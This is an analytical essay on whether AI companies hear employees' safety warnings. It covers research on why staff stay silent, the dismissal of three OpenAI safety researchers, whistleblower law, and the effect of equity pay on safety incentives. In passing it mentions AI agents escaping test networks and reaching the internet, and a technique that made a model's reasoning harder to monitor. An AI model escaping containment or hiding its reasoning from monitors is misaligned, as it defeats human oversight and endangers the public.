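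The most common reason for staying silent, which 30 per cent gave, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Almost as many were afraid of damaging a relationship. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion. A promise not to retaliate therefore addresses only the least common of these four reasons. The study is small, and its finding that 85 per cent had stayed silent "at least once" doesn't show how often they did so, which makes that figure weaker evidence than the reasons people gave.

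Many people keep quiet without ever having seen a colleague suffer for speaking. Detert and Edmondson (2011) examined this in *Implicit Voice Theories*, a set of four studies that began with about 190 interviews at a large technology company. They identified five beliefs that employees took for granted:

- the boss feels attached to the way things are, and will take criticism of it personally;
- nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution;
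- nobody should go over the boss's head;
- nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others;
- speaking up harms a career.

In their later surveys, these beliefs helped predict silence even after the researchers controlled for other known influences. Employees bring such beliefs with them from earlier jobs, or even from school, so a new manager who has never punished anyone may still hear very little from them.

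The belief that a concern needs solid data before anyone raises it is probably the most harmful one in AI safety. If the hypothetical tester holds it, she will wait for the longer tests to finish before she says anything, and by then the model will be on sale. Her best reason for concern is that she cannot explain what happened, but she will feel she ought to explain it before she speaks up. A company could counter this by adding a line to every test report for results the tester does not understand.

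Managers seem to affect whether employees speak up. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers in a restaurant chain. Employees spoke up more when they thought their manager listened to ideas and sometimes acted on them. This held after the researchers allowed for differences in the employees' personality, job satisfaction and type of work. The link was strongest among the best performers, so a manager who doesn't listen may lose more input from them than from other employees.

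A survey cannot rule out that speaking up a lot leads people to see their managers as open. *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (Coutifaris and Grant, 2022) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for criticism and others to tell their teams about criticism of themselves that they had already received. A year later, only the second group's teams still felt safer about speaking up. The research leader could try this by telling his team, in a quiet week, about the last time a tester found a mistake of his. The effect might not last through a launch that everyone's reputation depends on.

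### The way up, and the answer

A message can change on its way to the chief executive without anyone lying. The tester writes that three runs left the network, that she cannot explain them, and that the tests most likely to show more of this are unfinished. Her manager, who has 12 other results to report, writes "three network escapes, cause under investigation". The person who prepares the two-page summary changes this to "network anomalies in under 1 per cent of runs". Each version is true, but the chief executive can no longer tell that the tester wants to wait.

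The easiest remedy is to send the summary with a statement in her own words, perhaps limited to 100 words, that nobody else may edit. She could also attend the meeting. Both take up busy people's time, so the company would have to reserve them for go/no-go decisions.

Even when a concern reaches the person who decides, the reply may not address it. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives months before the agents broke out. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could ship on time. The employees say the company added no security measures.

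The Times says the executives ignored the two employees. The employees did get an answer, but it was about the schedule, and they had asked about monitoring. The Times saw the messages, which are stronger evidence than the employees' memories. OpenAI said that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. Executives at a company of that size presumably receive many warnings, and this one would be easier to judge if we knew roughly how many of the others came to nothing.

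Rosenbacke and colleagues want decision-makers to answer warnings in writing, and they want any later review to judge how the decision was made rather than its outcome. Reviewers would ask whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty, answered the warning and avoided retaliating against the critic. An executive who had done all this would have a good defence even if the outcome was bad.

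A written answer is most useful when the executive also states what would change their mind. OpenAI's executives could have replied that testing would continue without extra monitoring, but would stop if any agent reached the open internet. The team that spotted the models online in May would then have known that the executives had already decided to stop testing in that case. Setting a condition like this completes part of the second step in advance, provided that the people watching the tests know about it.

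### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases. Korbak and Balesni had pressed OpenAI to keep its models' written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, readable enough for people to monitor.

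The two sides agree on a good deal. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, describes how the case began. On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about a technique that supposedly made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on METR's review. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

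Korbak accepts that he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. Balesni accepts that he sent Greenblatt a proposal about keeping reasoning visible, and Wang accepts that she opened a sensitive email addressed to an executive. They disagree with OpenAI about whether any of this broke the rules, and about why the company acted.

In its statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) prints in full, OpenAI said that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers have described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, OpenAI added that they had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. OpenAI told the Journal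 that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say the company was still writing its policies on such investigations during this one, and that Korbak followed the policies as they stood. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed and had permission to talk to Greenblatt. Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to end it, and that she reported the opened email within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information and say OpenAI never gave them written reasons.

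They are less certain about the motive. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because of his warnings about monitoring, and Balesni at first called the reasons a pretext. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni later said part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in people who caused it less trouble. The best evidence would be how the company treated other employees who used disappearing messages with outsiders or opened somebody else's email. The company's account becomes much more convincing if it dismissed them too, as does the researchers' account if it only warned them.

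Several documents would also help: the policies that applied in the summer, the permission Balesni says he had, Wang's requests to the IT department, and the investigators' findings with their dates. The messages might have settled what Korbak and Balesni told Greenblatt, but any that have disappeared can't help either side. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, to which the researchers addressed their letter, could read the file and say whether it supported the company's account, so OpenAI need not publish any of it.

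Constantin reports that on 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees who warned about monitoring.

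The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors on 16 November. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. An employee who tells an assessor about a problem therefore cannot be sure that anyone else will hear about it.

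### What the remaining staff learn

A dismissal can silence other people even if the company had a good reason for it. OpenAI's remaining employees can see that three outspoken colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outsiders about safety, but they can't see the investigators' file. Someone who thinks the company is probably telling the truth may still decide not to report an odd test result if they see a one-in-five chance that their colleagues were fired for speaking out, especially if they have unvested shares to lose.

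Uncertainty about the rule makes this worse. OpenAI has not said what the three did, so a careful employee may avoid Signal, METR, Greenblatt and perhaps the whole subject of monitoring. If it had given a specific reason, such as sending a design document to a journalist, employees would know what to avoid. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, and no published survey confirms his claim, but it fits what Milliken and colleagues and Detert and Edmondson found in calmer workplaces.

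Staff may also remember earlier cases. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The company also has a serious argument. It must be able to dismiss people who leak its designs, and in this case a leak could do more than commercial harm, since rivals might copy a technique that makes models harder to monitor. Privacy in employment matters also protects employees. And if raising a safety concern made people impossible to dismiss, anyone who expected to lose their job would have a reason to raise one.

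Without discussing individuals, OpenAI could reduce the fear by telling its staff in writing which subjects they may discuss with outside assessors, in which apps, and who can give permission for the rest. Anthropic has done something like this in its agreement with METR. The Journal reports that Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Employees may disagree with limits like these, but they know what they are allowed to share.

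A company could also require a second opinion before it dismisses anyone who has raised a safety concern in the past year. Someone outside the chain of command, such as a member of the board's safety committee, would read the evidence and check that others had been treated the same way in similar cases. The employee would get the reasons in writing. If the case was urgent, the company could suspend the employee's access to its systems during the review, so the delay would do little harm.

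### Choosing a channel

Employees with a concern have several places to take it, and each suits a different kind of problem.

| Channel | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Fast, and knows the details | May be responsible for the launch or the fault |
| Head of safety | Can compare the concern with similar ones | May have no power to delay anything |
| Anonymous line | Helps people who fear punishment | Follow-up questions are difficult, and a small team may guess the author |
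| Board or its safety committee | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets seldom and relies on management for background |
| Regulator | Can demand documents, and the law protects some who report | Usually too slow for an imminent release |
| Press | Nobody inside the company can block it | Endangers the source's job and may expose secrets |
| Collective letter | Hard to punish hundreds of people | Takes time, and suits general demands better than particular ones |

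The tester has only a day, and her line manager may answer to the research leader, so she would do best to start with the head of safety. An anonymous report would hardly protect her, because only she has spent ten days reading those records, and anyone who received it would know who wrote it. An anonymous line is more useful to someone in a large department who has heard that a team switched off its monitoring.

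If the head of safety can't get a delay, her next step is to go to the board's committee. This is practical only if the committee has given her a way to reach it between meetings. A company can easily test the channel by sending the committee a message on a Wednesday evening and timing the reply.

There are good reasons to go to the press only as a last resort. But The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public, and members of Congress might never have learned of the two emails about monitoring if the Times hadn't published them. Employees who get a proper answer through an internal channel have less reason to go to the press.

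### Whom the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which makes large developers publish their frameworks, also protects some whistleblowers. Since January 2026, developers of the most computing-intensive models may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the breach or danger exists, but doesn't have to be right.

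A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The invented tester qualifies, but the commercial manager does not, even if she discovers that somebody changed the test results. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have qualified either. The law also leaves out contractors, who may do much of the testing. Other California law protects employees in general when they report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but much of what worries safety staff is legal.

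SB 53's protection depends on who receives a report as well as on the employee's job. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and other covered employees with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list journalists or outside safety organisations. If OpenAI had dismissed Korbak purely for talking to METR, these provisions might not have protected him, but they could cover his internal warnings about monitoring if those concerned a serious enough danger.

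That condition is hard to meet. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Three unexplained network escapes in a test fall far short of that. The tester might do better under the second heading, because a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. If the company promised in its framework to investigate every escape before release, she could report its failure to do so. If it said only that it "may consider" investigating, she would have nothing to report, so vague promises also leave a company's staff with less protection.

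Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must also share reports and responses with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. This helps with the third, fourth and fifth steps, since the company must accept the message, pass it up and say what it has done. But the procedure doesn't require the company to delay a release, which could happen long before the first monthly update.

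In court, the law somewhat favours the employee. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This is the right test for cases with mixed motives, and it would force a company to produce the kind of comparison with other employees that is missing from the public dispute over the three researchers.

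The European Union's whistleblower rules are broader. Since August 2026, they have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect contractors and former employees as well as current ones, and in some circumstances people who go public. Someone who works for an American company in San Francisco would probably have difficulty relying on them.

A group of Republican state attorneys general demanded that no one at OpenAI suffer for "protected whistleblowing activity" or for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. This shows that the subject concerns both political parties, but the letter gives employees no new rights.

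### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI and that Wang coined the term "pacing".

The employees have leverage because they are scarce. Curi (2026) explains in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that very few people can do this research at the highest level, and that companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will conclude they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit talent.

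By September, Amodei and Altman were both using the letter's language, but it is hard to know how much the letter influenced them, because the attack, METR's report and Coxon's resignation were also pushing them that way during those weeks. Curi gives a clearer example of influence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Even in that case, the companies' executives were also responding to a wider political backlash.

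Collective pressure is not always cautious. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used the same kind of letter to bring Altman back. They probably knew more about the company than the public did, but most had not seen the evidence the directors had.

A letter is also limited to requests that many people already understand. A thousand employees could agree that development was too fast because each of them could see it in their own work. No one could have collected signatures about the traffic in May, because only one team had seen it and that team did not yet know what it meant.

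## Pay, equity and promotion

Suppose the invented company has promised the research leader a bonus if the model comes out on Thursday. Anyone can check the launch date, but it is much harder to check whether he spent an extra week looking for leaks in the test environment, because closing a leak has no visible result that anyone could count. Even if he is conscientious, he may give the leaks less time than he would have without the bonus.

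### Rewarding what the company can measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) worked out the consequences in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the company sees only imperfect measures of the results. With two tasks, the formula for pay is

pay = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is a fixed salary, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results, and α₁ and α₂ are the rates the company pays for them. Let the first task be getting the model released and the second be finding dangers. If the company has no usable measure of the second, α₂ is zero and it only has to choose α₁.

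The best rate depends on what the employee stops doing to earn it. If we leave out the effects of risk, Holmström and Milgrom's answer comes to

α₁ = B₁ − s × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the company of an extra hour on each task, and s is the number of hours of safety work that each extra hour of launch work displaces. If the measured result depends partly on luck and the employee dislikes risk, any bonus should be smaller still.

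Without a bonus, the research leader might work 50 hours a week, 30 on the launch and 20 on looking for leaks, because he takes pride in a sound test environment. If an hour on the launch is worth $1,000 to the company and an hour on leaks is worth $1,500, his week is worth $60,000. With the bonus, he works 53 hours, 45 on the launch and 8 on leaks. His week is now worth $57,000, and the company still has to pay the bonus. Each extra hour on the launch displaces 0.8 hours of looking for leaks, so the formula gives 1,000 − 0.8 × 1,500, or −$200, and the company should not pay him a launch bonus. If looking for leaks were worth only $500 an hour, the best rate would be $600 per hour on the launch.

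The company would have trouble noticing its mistake, because the research leader works longer hours and still meets his deadline, and no report shows the 12 hours he no longer spends on leaks.

This argument for a plain salary assumes that he does some of the checking for its own sake. Someone who did only what the company rewarded would do little checking or launch work on a plain salary. The argument is also weaker if work on one task helps the other. Better records of what the agents do might speed up training as well as reveal escapes. In that case, s would be negative and a launch bonus would improve safety. This is more plausible early in a project than in the week before a release, when time for one task usually has to be taken from the other.

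Holmström and Milgrom also consider dividing the work between people. The company can pay one employee partly by results for the task it can measure, and pay another a salary for the task it can't. This is another reason to keep the tester's pay independent of the launch date. But the tester still needs records and answers from the research leader, whose bonus gives him a reason to delay them until Friday.

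### What the companies pay

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. That was about 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, adds that pay was on course to reach 46 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with about 15 per cent at Google before it went public. A few very large awards can raise an average substantially, so a typical OpenAI employee probably received less. OpenAI has not published separate figures for its safety staff.

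OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 plus an unspecified amount of equity for its head of preparedness. If the equity were only average for the company, it would make up nearly three-quarters of yearly pay. The official whose job most often involves recommending delays would then be paid mostly in shares, whose price a delay might lower.

Equity usually "vests" in stages, meaning employees own each part only after working at the company for a set time. In 2025, OpenAI told staff that it would end its six-month wait for the first part. Anthropic had a six-month wait in 2026.

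Anthropic's prospectus gives more detail about executives' pay than about anyone else's. Dario Amodei received $17.96 million in 2025, about 74 per cent of it in stock and options and less than 4 per cent in salary. Financial Express reports that his stock awards vest over time, but only if the registration of Anthropic's listing takes effect. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports the same condition for the awards executives received in 2026. Anthropic says these awards are meant to retain its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value, and neither article mentions a safety criterion.

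That aim covers only part of what the executives are supposed to do, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* points out that public benefit is likely to be much harder to measure than profit. A pay committee that wanted to reward both shareholder value and public benefit would have good data only on shareholder value, which the share price shows every trading day.

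Still, the absence of a safety criterion does not prove that the executives have bad incentives. Equity that vests with time does not pay more for releasing a model in March than in June. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch, including its effect on compensation. Under Anthropic's awards, the executives' equity would keep vesting during the delay and they would lose money only if the share price fell, whereas an executive with a bonus for launching that quarter would lose the whole bonus.

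The listing condition was a stronger incentive while it lasted. Until Anthropic listed in November 2026, anything that delayed the listing, including a safety problem serious enough to frighten investors, also delayed the executives' stock. Many private companies use such conditions, and there is no sign that this one changed a decision at Anthropic.

Elon Musk's award at SpaceX, which owns xAI, pays out if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and puts a million people on Mars, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. These targets are easy to measure and have nothing to do with the safety of AI models.

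No leading AI developer appears to have disclosed tying anyone's pay to how safe its models are. Microsoft comes closest, with a pay criterion for cybersecurity.

### Three million dollars in unvested shares

Fear of losing her job is likely to influence the invented tester far more than the share price, though people often suspect that employees keep quiet about dangers to protect the value of their shares. Suppose she has $3 million in unvested shares, and the two-week delay she wants would cut the share price by 2 per cent. The delay would cost her $60,000, but if the company dismissed her she would lose the whole $3 million, which is 50 times as much.

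The comparison also depends on how likely each loss is. If she were sure to get the delay, a 2 per cent chance of dismissal would cost her as much, on average, as the fall in the share price. If she thinks she has only a one-in-four chance of getting it, her expected loss on the shares is $15,000, which a 1-in-200 risk of dismissal would match. Few employees at OpenAI would put the risk that low after the October dismissals there.

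Someone whom other companies want to hire has less to fear from dismissal. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and had announced a move to Anthropic by the end of the month, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. If a rival replaced $2.4 million of the tester's $3 million, dismissal would cost her $600,000, still ten times as much as the delay. But Leike was famous and had resigned. An unknown tester whose employer says she broke its rules might get no such offer.

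A 2 per cent fall would also be hard to detect in a real share price. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen towards $1 trillion nine days later. Somebody who held $3 million in shares at the end of that first day would have lost more than $1 million on paper, regardless of what the safety staff did. This larger fall doesn't change the ratio in the example, because the cost of a delay and the cost of dismissal shrink by the same proportion.

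The people at the top, by contrast, would lose much more money from a fall in the share price than from being dismissed. Each Anthropic founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion around the time of the listing, so a 2 per cent fall would cost each of them at least $400 million. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei without cause, he would keep his vested shares and receive two years' salary, about $2.8 million, plus an extra year's vesting on his time-based awards.

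The founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity, so charities would bear most of the $400 million loss. This weakens the personal motive to protect the share price but may add a moral one, since someone who plans to give away $16 billion could easily feel a duty to preserve that amount.

### Leaving OpenAI and leaving Anthropic

Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take away employees' vested shares as well as their unvested ones. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people who left could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. The New York Times put his equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

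Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may not have read every clause he signed, in which case he did not know what his company was demanding of people who might criticise it.

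OpenAI reversed the policy within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. It said it was removing these terms and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

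The clause could have deterred criticism even if OpenAI, as it said, had never cancelled anyone's equity, because people may have stayed silent to keep theirs. Nobody can count the criticisms people withheld. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. Six signed anonymously, so some people were still afraid to speak openly after OpenAI's reversal.

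Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills.

Coxon would probably have made a lot of money by waiting. The size of the award is not public, but a $4 million award that vests evenly over four years would pay out $500,000 at the six-month mark. Someone who left after four months would give up $250,000 for each of the two months remaining. A rule like this puts the most pressure to stay on people who have just discovered what the company is like. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI made it cheaper for new employees to leave when it ended its own six-month wait.

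The money Coxon gave up makes it easier to believe that he means what he says, but it doesn't show that he is right about the danger. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried about what racing would do later. He also still had equity in OpenAI, where he worked before Anthropic, so he had other resources when he left and a financial stake in one of Anthropic's rivals.

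### Does equity make people more careful?

Equity arguably gives employees a reason to care about safety. A serious accident could ruin the company, and an employee who will own shares for years has more to lose from that than one who is paid only a salary and can find another job the following month.

In the example, the tester's unvested shares do give her a reason to be careful. Suppose she thinks that releasing on Thursday has a 5 per cent chance of leading to an accident that would halve the share price, and that two more weeks of tests would prevent it. Releasing on time would cost her $75,000 on average (5 per cent of $1.5 million), while the delay would cost her $60,000, so she is $15,000 better off with the delay. But if asking for the delay adds even half a percentage point to her chance of dismissal, the risk of losing those shares cancels that advantage and gives her a reason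 to stay quiet.

Shares also reflect only the harm that the company itself suffers. If an accident did $500 billion of damage to other people and lawsuits recovered a tenth of it, shareholders would have a financial reason to care about only $50 billion. A share price can't fall below zero, so once shares are worthless, further harm costs shareholders nothing. People want to avoid a catastrophe that kills everyone whether or not they own shares.

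How long people expect to hold their shares also matters. An employee who can sell vested stock next quarter has a reason to care about next quarter's price. Anthropic forbids its executives to hedge their shares against a fall in price and lets them trade only in set windows each quarter. These rules keep executives exposed to bad news for a few months at a time, but some of the dangers posed by the company's models could take years to appear.

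The best-known example of how employees with equity behave is the revolt at OpenAI in November 2023. Altman's dismissal threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion, and Time notes that the staff who campaigned for his return held valuable equity. The effect of that equity is hard to isolate, because many of them also liked Altman, feared for their jobs and saw no safety question in the dispute. But holding equity evidently did not lead them to wait and find out whether the directors had a good reason.

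The case is stronger for equity that people already own outright, because it lets them speak or resign without worrying about the rent. Mills observes that the researchers who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had presumably vested their stock first. This benefit depends on the company being unable to take the wealth away, which OpenAI's old exit agreements would have allowed.

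Large awards also influence who applies for a job. Most of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community, and the company now has more than 5,000 people. Former employees and others who know the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Some newcomers presumably came for the money, but any company that grew so fast would have trouble passing on its founders' habits, whatever it paid.

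### Who gets promoted

A tester who delays a launch may keep her job but still be passed over for promotion. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Ethan Burris, 2012) describes three studies, including experiments, in which managers rated employees who challenged existing practices as worse performers than those who made supportive suggestions. Managers were also less likely to back the challengers' ideas and tended to see the challengers as less loyal and more threatening.

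A tester who asks to postpone a launch is challenging the decision to go ahead. She could present the request more gently, perhaps as a way to avoid an embarrassing failure at launch. That might help her career, but her manager could then mistake an urgent warning for a helpful suggestion.

Burris's results come from ordinary workplaces, where objecting is rarely part of anyone's job. A manager may feel less threatened by someone employed to find faults, just as authors don't usually think their proofreaders disloyal. If so, a company could protect its safety staff by including raising objections in their job descriptions. An engineer on another team who notices something odd would not get that protection.

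There is almost no public evidence on promotion inside AI companies. The leading developers do not appear to publish detailed promotion criteria for their research and safety staff, or figures on how people fared after they objected to a launch. Former employees' accounts mostly concern computing power, testing time and culture. OpenAI and Anthropic also give many researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", so outsiders can't track careers by job title. Managers can also reward or punish people in less visible ways, such as by choosing who leads the next project or how much new equity each person gets.

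A company could check its own records for retaliation, but it would need a lot of them. Suppose it normally promotes 20 per cent of its technical staff each year, but promotes only 3 of the 30 people who objected to a launch, half the usual rate. Chance alone would produce a result at least that low about 12 per cent of the time, so after one year the company could not tell bad luck from retaliation. It would learn more by reading the 30 reviews and checking whether managers had called anyone "negative" or "not a team player" for raising an objection that later proved correct.

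### Linking pay to safety, and what goes wrong

Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig (2009), in *Financial Regulation and Securitization*, studied American subprime mortgages that lenders sold on to investors. Loans from lenders that paid their risk manager more, relative to the other top executives, defaulted less often. As in the bank studies, cautious lenders may simply have valued their risk managers more and paid them accordingly, in which case a pay rise alone would do little. Even so, a board that pays its head of safety a quarter of what it pays its head of research should consider whether it expects the head of research to prevail when the two disagree.

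A well-paid safety official also has more to lose. If the company gave her $10 million in unvested equity instead of $3 million, she might have more standing in meetings, but dismissal would cost her more than three times as much.

Microsoft tied executive pay partly to security after an American government review board criticised its "avoidable errors" in a 2023 breach, in which hackers read officials' email. Since July 2024, a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's annual bonus has depended on cybersecurity, and Microsoft reviews all its employees partly on their contribution to security. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to $79.1 million because most of it was stock. The cut was a public admission of responsibility,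 but it equalled only about 7 per cent of his total pay that year.

Cybersecurity is also easier to assess than most dangers from AI models. A board can ask how many old accounts the company has closed or how fast it repairs known flaws, but it has no comparable count of the ways a model might misbehave next year.

Basing pay on accident counts instead gives people a reason not to report accidents. When the contractor KFM was building part of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, it paid workers bonuses for avoiding recorded injuries. The California State Auditor (2006) found that the company's reported injury rate was about a quarter of the rate on similar projects, and warned that the bonuses might discourage workers from reporting injuries. Some of the difference may have come from safer work, but the bonuses made it impossible to tell how much.

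Even honestly reported counts can measure the wrong thing. In 2010, an explosion on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. The following year, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, based on its formula for the rate and potential severity of incidents, and paid its executives safety bonuses. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. The formula was based mainly on frequent, minor accidents, so it was a poor measure of the risk of a rare disaster.

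If an AI company paid a bonus for a year without serious incidents, its staff would probably classify more incidents as minor. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether an alert was serious enough to stop an evaluation. Staff making such a decision should not also have to consider how it would affect their colleagues' bonuses. Rewarding staff for each incident they report would cause the opposite problem, because they could report trivial events such as dropped connections.

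Pay could instead depend on conduct that people can't improve by hiding problems. A board could ask whether an executive allowed the planned tests to finish, answered objections in writing and obtained every required approval. Sharma wants clear consequences for managers who override safeguards without authority. Anthropic has a policy for recovering executives' pay after a restatement of its accounts, and it could extend this to executives who bypass a safeguard. But executives can satisfy such rules by completing the paperwork without looking for problems, so the policy would catch reckless executives more often than complacent ones.

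Deferring pay allows time for slow-moving harms to appear before the money is paid. British regulators required the most senior bankers to wait up to seven years for parts of their bonuses, then shortened the wait in 2025, partly to make London more competitive. AI companies would also be tempted to shorten deferrals, because a rival could offer to pay researchers sooner.

Deferral can also leave the tester worse off if she has to stay at the company to collect. The table shows how much of the award she would lose under four arrangements, assuming the $3 million would otherwise vest evenly over three years.

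| Arrangement | Loss if a delay cuts the share price by 2% | Loss if the company dismisses her |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that she loses on leaving | $60,000 | $3 million |
| The same shares, with an extra year's vesting after dismissal | $60,000 | $2 million |
| Shares that she receives in five years, wherever she works | $60,000 | Nothing |
| A fixed cash award that she loses on leaving | Nothing | $3 million |

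The cash award would remove only the smaller worry. Anthropic already gives its top executives the extra year's vesting, and safety staff need it more. Shares that the tester keeps wherever she works would free her from the fear of dismissal and the pressure to wait for a vesting date, while still giving her a stake in the company's future. These shares wouldn't encourage her to stay, so few companies would offer them widely. But only a small group of safety staff take part in go/no-go decisions, and a company might accept occasionally losing one of them to a rival in order to hear what they think.

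Many engineering companies have two career ladders, one for managers and one for technical specialists, so that specialists can rise without managing people. A third ladder for safety staff would let a panel promote the tester for the quality of her investigations, without asking the research leader how helpful she had been before the launch. The panel would need some members from outside safety, because safety staff alone might promote people for sounding alarming.

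Separate ladders can disappoint. Allen and Katz (1986), in *The Dual Ladder*, surveyed nearly 1,500 engineers and scientists in nine American organisations and found that many, particularly the older ones, cared more about interesting projects than about rising on either ladder. A title such as "principal safety investigator" might therefore mean little to the tester if the research leader still chose which models she could study and how many chips she could use. It could also turn out that nobody on the safety ladder ever gets to run a research team. The company can check for that by looking at which jobs its last five heads of safety took next.

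## Judging whether safety concerns change decisions

Suppose the chief executive of the invented company postpones the Thursday release by two weeks. The tester asked for that delay, but she may not be the reason for it. One of the large customers may have wanted more time, or a lawyer may have warned him about a hearing in Congress. To credit her concern, an outsider would need evidence that she raised it before he decided, that the release would otherwise have gone ahead as planned, and that her concern contributed to the delay.

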